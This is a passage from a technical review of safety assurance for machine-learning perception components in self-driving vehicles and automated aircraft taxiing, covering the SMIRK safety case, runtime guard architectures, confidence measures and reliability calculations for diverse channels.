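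The team also claims that the numerical requirements are a valid interpretation of the need to brake for pedestrians. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the limits for misses and false detections. The team supports these choices with workshops, a formal inspection by people from the partner organisations, and the system tests. None of this shows the accident risk of a detector that just met the limits. Showing that would take a calculation like the one for the transport vehicle. Without it, the team should claim only that the component meets the developers' chosen thresholds.

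Even this narrower claim fails for one requirement as written. The fourth requirement in the results table is that 99% of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, but the team tested whether at least 97% did. With the check, 97.7% did. The detector alone would meet the 99% requirement, but it produces too many false detections, so neither version meets all four requirements as written on the verification data. In Assurance 2.0, this would be a rebutting defeater, and the team would have to improve the check or justify the looser limit.

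The last claim is that the input check will keep the component safe in use by detecting erroneous inputs and outputs. This is not true for missed pedestrians. The check runs only after the detector has found someone, so it can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed, and it can cause a miss by wrongly rejecting a real one. Because a rejected object stays rejected, a single wrong decision could prevent SMIRK from braking for that person at all.

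The check reduces ghost braking, and the team measured the detector and check together, so it didn't have to assume that they fail independently. But both were trained on the same three human models, and the objects in the tests were all plain shapes. A scarecrow or a life-size picture of a person might cause both to fail because it looks like a pedestrian, which would be a common-cause failure. The evidence supports a claim that SMIRK doesn't brake for these shapes in the simulator, but not a general claim about objects on the road.

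The system meets the processing-speed requirement as worded, at least on the computer used in the tests. The requirement explicitly refers to speed in the Pro-SiVIC simulation, so no inference about a real car is needed.

### Stated limits and later work

Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They say that the simulator offered little variety in non-pedestrian objects, since a scene contains only what somebody adds to it. All the people had the same radar signature and all the shapes had another, simpler one, so more realistic signatures might have affected the system tests. The case does not cover deliberate attacks or interactions with the car's other driver-assistance systems. Their log of erroneous behaviour records the difficulties with partly hidden people, distant children and objects close to the car, but does not list the higher miss rate for the construction worker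 among its main findings.

The safety case is also complete only in a limited sense. RISE describes it as restricted to the new problems that machine learning introduces. The team assumed the rest of the development met ISO 26262, and they provided no assurance for the external software tools. The published argument is still large for such a simple road, with 34 documents, data sets and other items required by AMLAS. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles, but think the data and deployment stages would have to change most.

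Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK case as independent evidence of AMLAS's benefits and limits. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the qualities required of the data, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid in use. The difficulty of defining precise metrics is the problem with SMIRK's thresholds, and better documentation would not solve it.

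*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for having few tools to manage evidence or generate safety cases. The first criticism applies well to SMIRK, whose case relies on the input check for safety in use. It applies less to the 2025 version of AMLAS, which calls for monitoring both the component's performance and changes in its surroundings, although Paterson and colleagues still list continuous assurance as future work. AMLAS was designed mainly for components trained on labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to components that learn by trial and error from rewards.

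## A camera sensor watched by guards: the runtime-monitor argument

SMIRK's designers added a second neural network to reject detections that didn't resemble the training images. The Adelard templates include a more general argument of this kind for a learned camera sensor inside a monitor architecture, where guards check the sensor while the vehicle is running and trigger a recovery action, such as slowing down, when they detect a problem. The guards and the recovery action must be highly trustworthy, but the sensor can be less so. Bloomfield and colleagues note that nuclear power plants have similar protection systems and most trading venues have safeguards against extreme price movements.

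### The operating region

The design depends on an operating region, a set of conditions in which the system can safely use the sensor. The team first has to find a region that is both safe and useful. "Dry weather at noon" might be safe, but the vehicle could rarely drive. The team also has to describe the region in terms that are easier to assure than the sensor itself. A minimum light level is suitable because a photocell can measure it, whereas checking for "scenes in which the network recognises people" during a journey would require a better network.

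The team then has to show that the system can detect that it is leaving the region early enough for the recovery action to work. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s takes 2 seconds to detect a change in the light and then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 20 metres before it starts to brake and another 25 before it stops. If it relies only on a photocell on its roof, it will stop 45 metres inside an unlit tunnel. The team could give the vehicle a map of tunnels or lower its speed limit. At 3 m/s, it would stop after about 8 metres.

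### From the top claim to the recovery action

The top claim is that the sensor, guards and recovery functions together satisfy a safety property. Three claims support it:

- the learned sensor has the properties claimed in its own argument;
- the guards detect when the system may be leaving the permitted region;
- the recovery action brings the system back into the region.

The sensor template provides the argument for the first claim. Bloomfield and colleagues don't develop the third claim, because recovery is handled by conventional software that engineers know how to assure, but do list recovery actions such as correcting the vehicle's course, continuing at reduced speed, halting temporarily, or abandoning the journey. If every sensor fails, the vehicle needs an "eyes closed" strategy, which might be to slow down and stop.

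This treatment of recovery is rather brief for a road vehicle. Engineers can show that the software stops the vehicle when it should, but whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle is. The TIGARS team had already identified an unnecessary stop in a junction as a hazard.

A side-claim has to justify combining the three claims, because all of them can be true without making the vehicle safe. For example, the guard might detect fog within one second and the brakes stop the vehicle within another three, but that is too slow to protect a person the vehicle will reach in two seconds. The team also has to analyse how independent the guards are of the sensor, because a common-cause failure could disable both.

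Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example. The argument relies more on the guards than on the sensor, so the guards need higher assurance. A learned guard would be more complex and might be impossible to verify, and engineers could not use some conventional techniques to build confidence in it. Keeping machine learning out may not be possible in every self-driving car, since some guards may need perception of their own.

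The template splits the guard claim into separate claims for an environment guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. The team then has to argue for each guard's feasibility, requirements and implementation. This may be much easier for a photocell than for a statistical measure of a network's confidence.

### The environment guard and learned confidence

An environment guard checks whether the vehicle's surroundings are unlike those in the training data. Conventional sensors can measure large differences, such as darkness. The guard might check for some of these at startup and periodically afterward. Subtle differences may show up only in a combination of inputs. Low winter sun on wet cobbles, for example, might be unlike anything in the training images even though the light level and temperature are ordinary.

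For subtle differences, the guard can use a measure of the network's confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a study that identified more than 50 such measures for one task, estimating depth from pairs of images. One measure they examine is learned confidence, which the network produces along with its answer.

In ordinary training, a procedure compares the network's prediction P with the correct answer T. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that grows as P gets further from T. To learn confidence, the network also produces a number c between 0 and 1, and the procedure calculates the loss on

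cP + (1 − c)T

instead of on P. When c is low, the result is closer to the correct answer, so the network loses less for a mistake. The procedure adds a penalty for low c, since otherwise the network could always set c to zero.

For example, suppose an image shows a pedestrian, so the correct probability for "pedestrian" is 1. Let the loss be the negative natural logarithm of the adjusted probability, and let the penalty be −ln c. The totals are then:

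| Network's probability for "pedestrian" | c | Adjusted probability | Loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Low confidence reduces the total when the prediction is poor and increases it when the prediction is good. Over many images, the network learns to give a low c where it is likely to be wrong.

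On the road, the guard has no correct answer to compare with, so it reacts when c falls below a threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked well to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The best threshold for detecting wrong answers was very close to the best one for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A team might therefore be able to choose a threshold without collecting a large set of unfamiliar images.

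These experimental results are encouraging, but this training procedure uses only familiar images, so it does not directly teach the network to lower c for unfamiliar ones. The success may not carry over to a different camera or kind of scene. Developers can also rescale c by changing the penalty, so a c of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times in ten.

Using learned confidence also weakens the decision to keep machine learning out of the guards, because the confidence estimate comes from the same network whose output may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that learned confidence is unlikely to provide enough diversity on its own, and they add a health guard.

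### The health guard and small changes to an image

A health guard checks for signs that a small change to the input would change the network's output. Bloomfield and colleagues use attribution-based confidence, which makes many slightly altered copies of an input and measures the share that keep the same label.

An image has too many pixels for the guard to try every small change, so the method concentrates on the features that matter most to the answer. It first calculates an attribution for each feature, which is that feature's contribution to the network's score compared with a baseline, such as a black image. If xⱼ is the value of feature j and Aⱼ its attribution, then with a baseline of zero, the method replaces feature j with the baseline with probability

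pⱼ = |Aⱼ / xⱼ| / Σ|Aₖ / xₖ|.

A toy detector divides an image into four regions, each with a value of 1. The region with the head and shoulders adds 5 to the "pedestrian" score, the legs add 3, and two patches of background add 1 each. The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 4.5. The full score is 10, so the method blacks out the regions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

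If the head and shoulders remain, the score is at least 5 and the label stays the same. If they disappear, the label survives only when the other three regions remain. The expected share of copies that keep the label is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.78.

If the method blacked out each region with a probability of 0.25, the share would be 0.86. Concentrating on the important regions gives the lower figure, so Bloomfield and colleagues call the measure conservative. That description depends on the attributions being accurate, which the team would have to justify.

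The method treats the network as a black box, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that, unlike learned confidence, it needs no recalibration after retraining. A team using attribution-based confidence would still need evidence that a low share is associated with dangerous errors in its own application.

The check could also be too slow. If the network takes 20 milliseconds for each image and the guard runs 100 copies one after another, the check takes 2 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would need more computing power, and using fewer copies would give a less precise result.

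### Why the two measures can't replace each other

Suppose none of the detector's training images showed a person wrapped in a foil blanket, and the detector labels such a person as background. Small changes to the image may not change that label, so attribution-based confidence could be close to 100% even though the detector has missed the person. Bloomfield and colleagues mention some evidence that the measure can detect unfamiliar inputs, but they doubt it would do so in every application, especially where the network's answer is stable.

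The opposite can happen in familiar surroundings. On an ordinary street in daylight, a person half hidden by a lamp post may be close to the boundary between "pedestrian" and "background". The environment guard might not flag the scene, but the health guard would detect that small changes to the image alter the classification.

Learned confidence might also fall in the second example if the network often made mistakes on similar training images. But developers set a target for the total penalty during training, which in effect requires some uncertainty even if the images are all easy or all hard. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that in extreme cases, c may then provide no information about how likely the network is to be right about each familiar image.

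Using both guards still leaves a gap. If the network gives the person in the foil blanket a high c and a stable wrong label, neither guard will react.

### What a behaviour guard can check

A behaviour guard checks the sensor's inputs and outputs against permitted ranges and invariants (relationships that should always hold). SMIRK's rule that pedestrians cannot fly is an example. A guard might also reject a detection of a pedestrian moving at 50 m/s, or compare the camera's distance estimate with a LiDAR's.

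Bloomfield and colleagues think such a guard is impractical where nobody can define normal behaviour. Some limits also depend on the circumstances, so a speed that is acceptable on a dry road may be too high in rain. The raw outputs of a neural network are particularly hard to bound because a small change in the input can have a large effect.

Over a longer period, though, a behaviour guard can look for signs of distribution shift. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian in 12% of images during its first month and 4% in its sixth. Each output is within the permitted range, but the drop suggests that something is wrong. The detector may be missing people in winter coats, or fewer people may be using the road. The guard can't distinguish these causes, so somebody has to label a sample of the images. Monitoring over months is also too slow to protect the first person the detector misses. It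 is more useful for deciding when to retest or retrain, while an environment guard is meant to react to a single unfamiliar scene.

### Doubts about the guards

Bloomfield and colleagues list thirteen defeaters for the monitor architecture, collected in the Adelard workshops, and another four that they consider important but out of scope. They include:

| Doubt | Suggested answers |
|---|---|
| Guards react too readily, or not readily enough | Analyse the trade-off between false alarms and misses, and simulate the wider system early |
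| Sensor and guard share inputs or find the same situations difficult | Use different data and separate computers, or justify a level of dependence |
| Checks or recovery take too long | Simplify the guards, and raise an alert when timing becomes tight |
| Nobody has validated the confidence measures sufficiently | Independent review and analysis |
| The system can't detect that it has left the permitted region | Define the operating requirements well, test, and restrict use |
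| Tests don't cover the whole permitted region | Test more |

A guard that raises false alarms can make the vehicle less safe by braking for no reason. If a guard makes 10 checks a second and gives a false alarm in 1 check in 10,000, it will stop the vehicle about once every 17 minutes. The team could require three alarms in a row, which would remove many of the false ones but delay the guard's reaction by 0.2 seconds.

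Bloomfield and colleagues describe two measures of this trade-off. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs for which the network is wrong but confident enough for the system to use its answer. The remaining accuracy rate is the share for which it is right and confident enough. A guard that rejects every input has a remaining error rate of zero, but the vehicle never moves. On a set of German traffic-sign images, some methods achieved a remaining accuracy rate above 80% and a remaining error rate below 0.1%, but the backup might still have to handle almost a fifth of the images. SMIRK's input check, which rejected the construction worker along with the plain shapes, involved the same trade-off.

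**Shared inputs.** If a guard reads the same camera as the sensor, glare can affect both at once. A separate computer would not help. The team would need a different kind of input, such as LiDAR, and would have to check that the two sensors don't both perform badly in the same weather. A guard reduces the sensor's probability of failure only to the extent that it catches the sensor's failures.

**Unvalidated confidence measures.** Some confidence measures come with a mathematical proof, but the proof may not cover what the guard needs. Inductive conformal prediction, for example, sets aside some labelled images, records how far the network's answers were from the correct ones, and compares the network's answer for a new image with these records. If familiar new images come from the same distribution as those set aside, the team can limit how often the guard gives false alarms on them, but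 the proof doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the guard will miss. Bloomfield and colleagues expect teams to provide evidence that the assumptions of such proofs hold. They also think testing a confidence measure will probably take more diverse data than validating the network did, and possibly more data overall.

A guard can miss sensor output that is unstable but stays inside the permitted region, a limitation that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss in the text but leave out of their list. A sensor might report a person 40 metres ahead, then 15, then 40 again in successive images. If the permitted range is 0 to 100 metres, a simple range check accepts all three. A limit on how fast the distance can change would catch this example, but not a label that switches between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing the sensor with a continually updated model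 of the surroundings, so that no single sensor has to be highly reliable. The team would then have to justify the model, including any assumption that its sensors fail independently.

### Four kinds of answer

From the list of defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues draw four kinds of answer: more or better evidence, a simpler design, a narrower claim, and a different or more detailed argument. Suppose a guard analyses camera images to detect fog, and a reviewer objects that it may miss thin fog. The team might respond in any of these ways:

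| Kind of answer | Response to the doubt about thin fog | What the team still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence | Test the guard in fog of many densities | The test fog resembles the fog on the route |
| Simpler design | Replace the image analysis with an instrument that measures visibility | The instrument measures visibility where the camera is looking |
| Narrower claim | "The guard detects fog that reduces visibility below 60 metres" | The detector works when visibility is above 60 metres |
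| Different argument | Claim that the guard misses fog at most once in 1,000 occurrences, instead of claiming that it always works | The vehicle is safe enough with that failure rate |

The last answer replaces an argument about correctness with one about reliability. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest this for guards that contain machine learning, because it may be impossible to verify everything such a guard does. A reliability claim is easier to support, but the team has to recalculate the vehicle's risk using the new failure rate.

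If the detector begins to miss people when visibility falls below 80 metres, the narrower fog claim does not cover visibilities between 60 and 80 metres.

Some of the suggested answers don't fit the four kinds neatly. Giving the guards different inputs and their own computer makes the design more complex, so the team has to show that the additions don't introduce new failures.

### How a defeater changed the argument diagram

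Bloomfield and colleagues show how a doubt changes the diagram using the side-claim that the guards work together adequately. At first, results from modelling and analysis support the side-claim directly. Somebody then objects that the model may not be valid. The team responds by adding detail between the results and the side-claim. In simplified form, the argument changes as follows:

- **Before:** the model's results show that the guards work together.
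- **After:** the guards work together in the model, and the model represents the vehicle and its surroundings well enough, so the guards work together on the vehicle.

The revised argument separates the claim that was measured from the claim that is useful. The team now knows it needs evidence about the model, perhaps from comparing its predictions with track trial results. Bloomfield and colleagues also add a branch for other doubts, including whether the confidence measures are suitable and whether the model is detailed enough. They then insert the expanded argument into the diagram for the whole monitor architecture.

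Some of the new side-claims and defeaters have no evidence yet. Bloomfield and colleagues say the team can look for evidence or treat them as assumptions in the wider case. An assumption such as "the model is valid" would leave the original doubt in place, so under Assurance 2.0 the team should also estimate the resulting risk and accept it as a residual doubt. The example does not include this step and deals with confidence only informally. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to find defeaters systematically is still a research problem.

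### Guards on a taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to build and test a similar architecture for aircraft, using a Boeing platform for automated taxiing. The work was part of the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design. A neural network estimates the position of the runway's centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by this estimate.

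Three monitors calculate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in other ways:

- a GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from its measured velocity;
- a vision monitor finds the painted line using conventional edge and pattern detection;
- an inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when the other two are unavailable.

A selector chooses the monitor with the most confident estimate. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, based partly on how far from the line the aircraft is predicted to be. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. This is a sensible way to handle monitors that raise too many alarms, because slowing down first when a reading is doubtful delays the aircraft only a little.

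A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. The system uses the result to help decide when the aircraft can recover from a slowdown or halt. The other monitors can therefore trigger an intervention even when this one wrongly classifies the input as similar to the training data.

To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. In one demonstration, the training images all came from the morning and the aircraft taxied at 16:00. In another, the images came from the afternoon and the aircraft taxied at noon. According to Cofer, the monitors intervened and maintained safety in both.

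The demonstrations support the claim that the monitors can compensate for this kind of defect, but Cofer gives no figures for missed dangers or unnecessary stops. The monitors are also not fully independent, because the system uses the vision monitor to reset the GPS position and starts the inertial monitor from the best GPS or vision estimate. An error in the vision monitor could therefore spread to the other two. A safety case would need evidence about how often this could happen, particularly in lighting that also affects the network.

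The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both follow those specifications. The proofs do not show that the position estimates are accurate. The team's assurance argument covers the diversity of the monitors, the correctness of the selector and contingency manager, and the choice of recovery action. Like the Adelard template, it relies mainly on conventional components.

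Other work on taxiing shows why an independent estimate of position matters. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing required TaxiNet, its experimental taxiing system, to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In many of the simulations in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), a learned taxiing system followed an imaginary centreline more than 5 metres from the real one. A guard that checked only whether the network's estimates were steady and within range might have missed this error, but an accurate GPS monitor would have detected that the aircraft was in the wrong place.

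In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2023), He and Schumann add a second network. The system switches between the two networks as conditions change and uses a conventional fallback if neither is adequate. In simulations with dirt on the camera lens, the network that usually performed better failed when the dirt was in certain places, while the other was less sensitive to it. The monitor could therefore switch networks when it detected dirt in one of those places.

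One of their example rules permits a switch only after the image has been fuzzy for 10 seconds, to prevent the system from repeatedly changing networks. At a taxiing speed of 5 m/s, the aircraft would cover 50 metres in that time. This delay may be acceptable when the current network is still safe and another would merely perform better, but the system would need a faster rule when approaching a safety limit. He and Schumann leave harmful effects during the switch to future work.

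Boeing has continued to test automated taxiing, and Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports demonstrations under a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to set regulatory requirements for safety-related AI. In the system Boeing (2025) describes, pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, so they would also act as guards. A safety case would need evidence that they could recognise a failure and take over in time. The Adelard template lists this problem among its defeaters but leaves it out of scope.

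## How much reliability can be shown for a guarded sensor

Guards make a learned sensor safer, but the safety case still needs a figure for how often the sensor and its guards will fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues treat this as a separate question in the Adelard templates. They assume that other parts of the case have already justified the algorithm, training data and tools, so only the failure rate remains to be shown.

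They sort the evidence into four layers: results on public data sets, results on the developers' own data, simulation, and use in the real environment. Ideally, a chain of models would relate the figure from each layer to the next. Every claim in the chain includes a property, an environment and the evidence, for example "finds 90% of pedestrians", "in the driving simulator" and a test report. Applying this claim to real roads changes the environment, so the team has to show that the figure would stay the same. Turning it into a claim about collisions changes the property, so the team has to do a calculation.

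### From benchmark scores to failures per demand

Engineers usually state the reliability of a protection system as its probability of failure on demand, which benchmarks for object detectors don't measure. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as when a person is in the vehicle's path.

One difference is what counts as an error. Benchmarks usually apply the same half-overlap rule as SMIRK's developers. Under this rule, a box in the right place can pass even if it is 41% too wide and 41% too tall, but a box of the right size fails if it is shifted by 19% of its width and height. The vehicle should brake in both cases. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a study of two detectors in which most false detections of people were errors of position. Benchmarks may therefore count many harmless errors, but misses are a more serious problem. In 2021, the best average recall on the COCO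 website was 0.69, even for detectors that could mark 100 objects in each image. That average includes stricter overlap rules, but Bloomfield and colleagues still thought it fell short of what a vehicle relying only on such a detector would need by at least a factor of ten.

The other difference is that an encounter produces many images. Suppose a detector finds a person in 90% of benchmark images, and each encounter provides 12 images before the vehicle has to brake. If the misses occur independently, the detector will miss a person in all 12 images about once in a trillion encounters, but if it always misses the same people, it will miss 1 person in 10 with the same benchmark score.

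Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, from an acceptable failure rate to a benchmark score. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are also looking for the sign, so a missed warning counts as minor, and the safety analysis allows the learned component to fail in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them. If m is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

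P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. At m = 0.124, this gives 0.0002, the most the analysis allows. Pai sets the requirement at m = 0.1, or a recall of 0.9, which gives about 0.00005.

Pai acknowledges that successive images from a moving camera are not independent. He argues that the team can still use the calculation to set requirements, but not to verify them, and must test the component on realistic sequences. This defence is only partly convincing, because a detector that misses the same 1 sign in 10 in every image has a recall of 0.9 but fails in 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the limit. The team would therefore have to count failures per taxi operation, however good the score per image was.

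### Five sensors that vote

No single sensor has to be highly reliable if the vehicle combines several. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991.

The majority is therefore wrong in about 0.9% of cases, compared with 10% for each sensor.

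Now suppose that 2% of cases defeat all five sensors at once, perhaps because nobody included people in foil blankets in the training data. Each sensor is still right 90% of the time overall, so its error rate in the remaining cases must be (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.2%. At that rate, the majority is wrong in about 0.48% of the remaining cases. Its overall error rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0048 = 0.025.

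The majority is now wrong 2.5% of the time, nearly three times the rate in the first calculation. Adding sensors would hardly help, because the shared weakness keeps the rate from falling below 2%. If nine sensors were independent, their majority would be wrong about 0.09% of the time.

Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference, because each is right 90% of the time either way. The team has to test all five on the same scenes and count how often they fail together. Five independent sensors would all be wrong in 1 case in 100,000, so even two such failures in a few hundred scenes would be strong evidence of a shared weakness. But this works only if the scenes include the cases that make the sensors fail.

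Bloomfield and colleagues say that a claim of independence needs evidence about possible shared causes. They expect rain to cause different errors in different sensors, so the system can notice the disagreement. But if an object was missing from the training data, all the sensors may agree on the wrong answer. One of their example claims is that two cameras, each with a recall of 0.85, will both miss a vehicle only 2% of the time. That figure is 0.15 × 0.15, which assumes that the cameras' misses are independent. The rate could be as high as 15% if both cameras miss the same vehicles.

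### A simple channel that might be perfect

Software engineers found the same problem decades ago. In experiments, programs written by separate teams for the same task failed together more often than chance would predict, because some demands are harder for every team. Suppose that 1 demand in 10 is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random 1 in 10 of the hard demands and never on the others. Each program has a failure rate of 0.01, so multiplying the rates gives 0.0001. But the programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, which is ten times as many.

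Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for some systems. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software, and the secondary system was much simpler and hard-wired. Littlewood and Rushby ask whether a channel as simple as the secondary system can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. They call a channel "perfect" if its design will never cause a critical failure.

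Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, so it provides no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

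P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

This result has several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe by itself, and the two share almost no equipment.
- A perfect B prevents every critical failure. A proof that its software meets a specification is not enough if the specification is wrong.
- The tests used to estimate pA represent actual use, and somebody can tell whether A responded correctly.
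- The assessors' doubts about A are separate from their doubts about B.

The last condition may fail if, for example, both channels rely on the same misunderstanding of what the system should do. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes and assume that the system always fails if one is present. The limit becomes approximately C + pA × pB. They suggest 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for pA and 0.01 for pB, which gives

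0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002.

Half of this comes from C. If the assessors became ten times surer that B was perfect, the limit would fall only to 0.000011.

### The cost of false alarms

A guard on a moving vehicle differs from a reactor's second protection system because the vehicle depends on the sensor all the time, and the guard only interrupts it. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use failure rates per hour for this kind of design and include the cost of unnecessary interruptions:

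risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × P₂).

The first half covers dangerous errors that the guard doesn't catch. c₁ is the cost of such an error, M₁ is the rate of these errors caused by equipment that the sensor and guard share, F is the sensor's own rate of dangerous errors, and P₁ is the probability that the guard is imperfect at catching them. The second half covers false alarms in the same way, with G as the rate at which an imperfect guard would raise them.

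In an invented example, a sensor makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, and its guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect at catching these errors. Shared equipment causes one uncaught error in 100,000 hours. The rate of uncaught errors is then at most 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00002 per hour. Shared equipment also causes one false alarm in 1,000 hours. The guard has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect at avoiding false alarms, and if it is, it raises one every 10 hours. The total false alarm rate is 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 per hour.

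If an uncaught error causes 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm causes 1, the risk is 0.02 units per hour from errors and 0.002 from false alarms. But if the vehicle often stops in junctions and a false alarm causes 100 units of harm, false alarms contribute 0.2 units per hour, ten times as much as the errors. The guard is still worth having, since the risk without it would be 10 units per hour, but the team would lower the risk most by reducing false alarms.

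### Why a learned guard does not qualify

A network can hardly be called possibly perfect. A single failure in the final tests refutes a claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the team must then replace the whole channel. Almost any network that checks camera images will fail some test, and one that passed them all would still lack the other usual evidence for perfection, a simple design and a proof that it meets a specification. After a failure, the probability that the network is imperfect is 1, and the limit is no better than the sensor's own failure rate. The guard may still be useful, but the team has to measure how often it and the sensor fail together.

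In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the idea to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure rate is so low that it is practically equivalent to perfection. This relaxes the condition but helps little with a learned guard, because the team would have to show that the guard has a much lower failure rate than the sensor.

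Even a conventional guard may not meet the condition that a perfect B prevents every critical failure. A photocell and a few lines of code might detect darkness perfectly, but they would not help if the sensor missed a person in a foil blanket at noon. The formula could cover the sensor's failures in the dark, but the team would need another argument for its other failures.

A monitored property can also be a poor sign of danger. In 1997, the Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 had a monitor that classed roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible. When the aircraft stalled and did roll that fast, the monitor registered a data bus failure and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the monitor worked as its designers intended. How well a property indicates danger varies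 between situations, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a question of reliability rather than perfection. The same reasoning applies to a behaviour guard that rejects "impossible" pedestrians.

### How many trials without a failure

If a system fails on a proportion p of demands, the probability that it completes n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A team therefore needs about 3/p failure-free demands to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4.7/p demands in total.

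Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 100 demands takes about 300 demands, and 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. The transport vehicle in the earlier example met 1,000 people a year, so one vehicle would need 30 years to test its detector that many times. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) start from the 2013 death rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that a self-driving car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death.

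The software also has to stay the same throughout the trials. Bloomfield and colleagues think that reusing trial results from an earlier version of a learned component is probably infeasible, so a team that retrains its detector after 29,000 successful encounters would have to start the trials again.

Road data that companies already publish provide weaker support. One example claim in the templates is that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, based on 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles. A disengagement happens when the automation hands over to the human driver or the driver takes over. The claim appears to count each one as a crash, although Google's simulations suggested that only about 1 in 5 of the drivers' own interventions prevented a collision. Bloomfield and colleagues give two different crash rates for ordinary American cars, about 2 per million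 miles and 4.7 per million miles. With either rate, a limit of 89 is far too high to show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

### What prior belief adds

Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the number of trials needed by using what the team already believes. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the trials and updates these probabilities afterwards. Few assessors could justify such a detailed starting belief. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less, mainly a probability θ that the failure rate is already no higher than some engineering goal ε. Their method then uses the starting belief that fits this statement and gives the lowest confidence after the trials.

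When no failures occur, the worst case puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p. For 95% confidence, the number of failure-free demands is then approximately

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε).

Suppose that the transport vehicle's team wants to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, and its engineering goal was 1 in 100,000:

| Belief that the detector already meets the goal | Failure-free encounters needed |
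|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The calculation without prior belief requires 30,000, so a strong belief removes most of that requirement and a weak one nearly doubles it. For the fatality claim, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are needed with a 90% belief that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million with a 10% belief.

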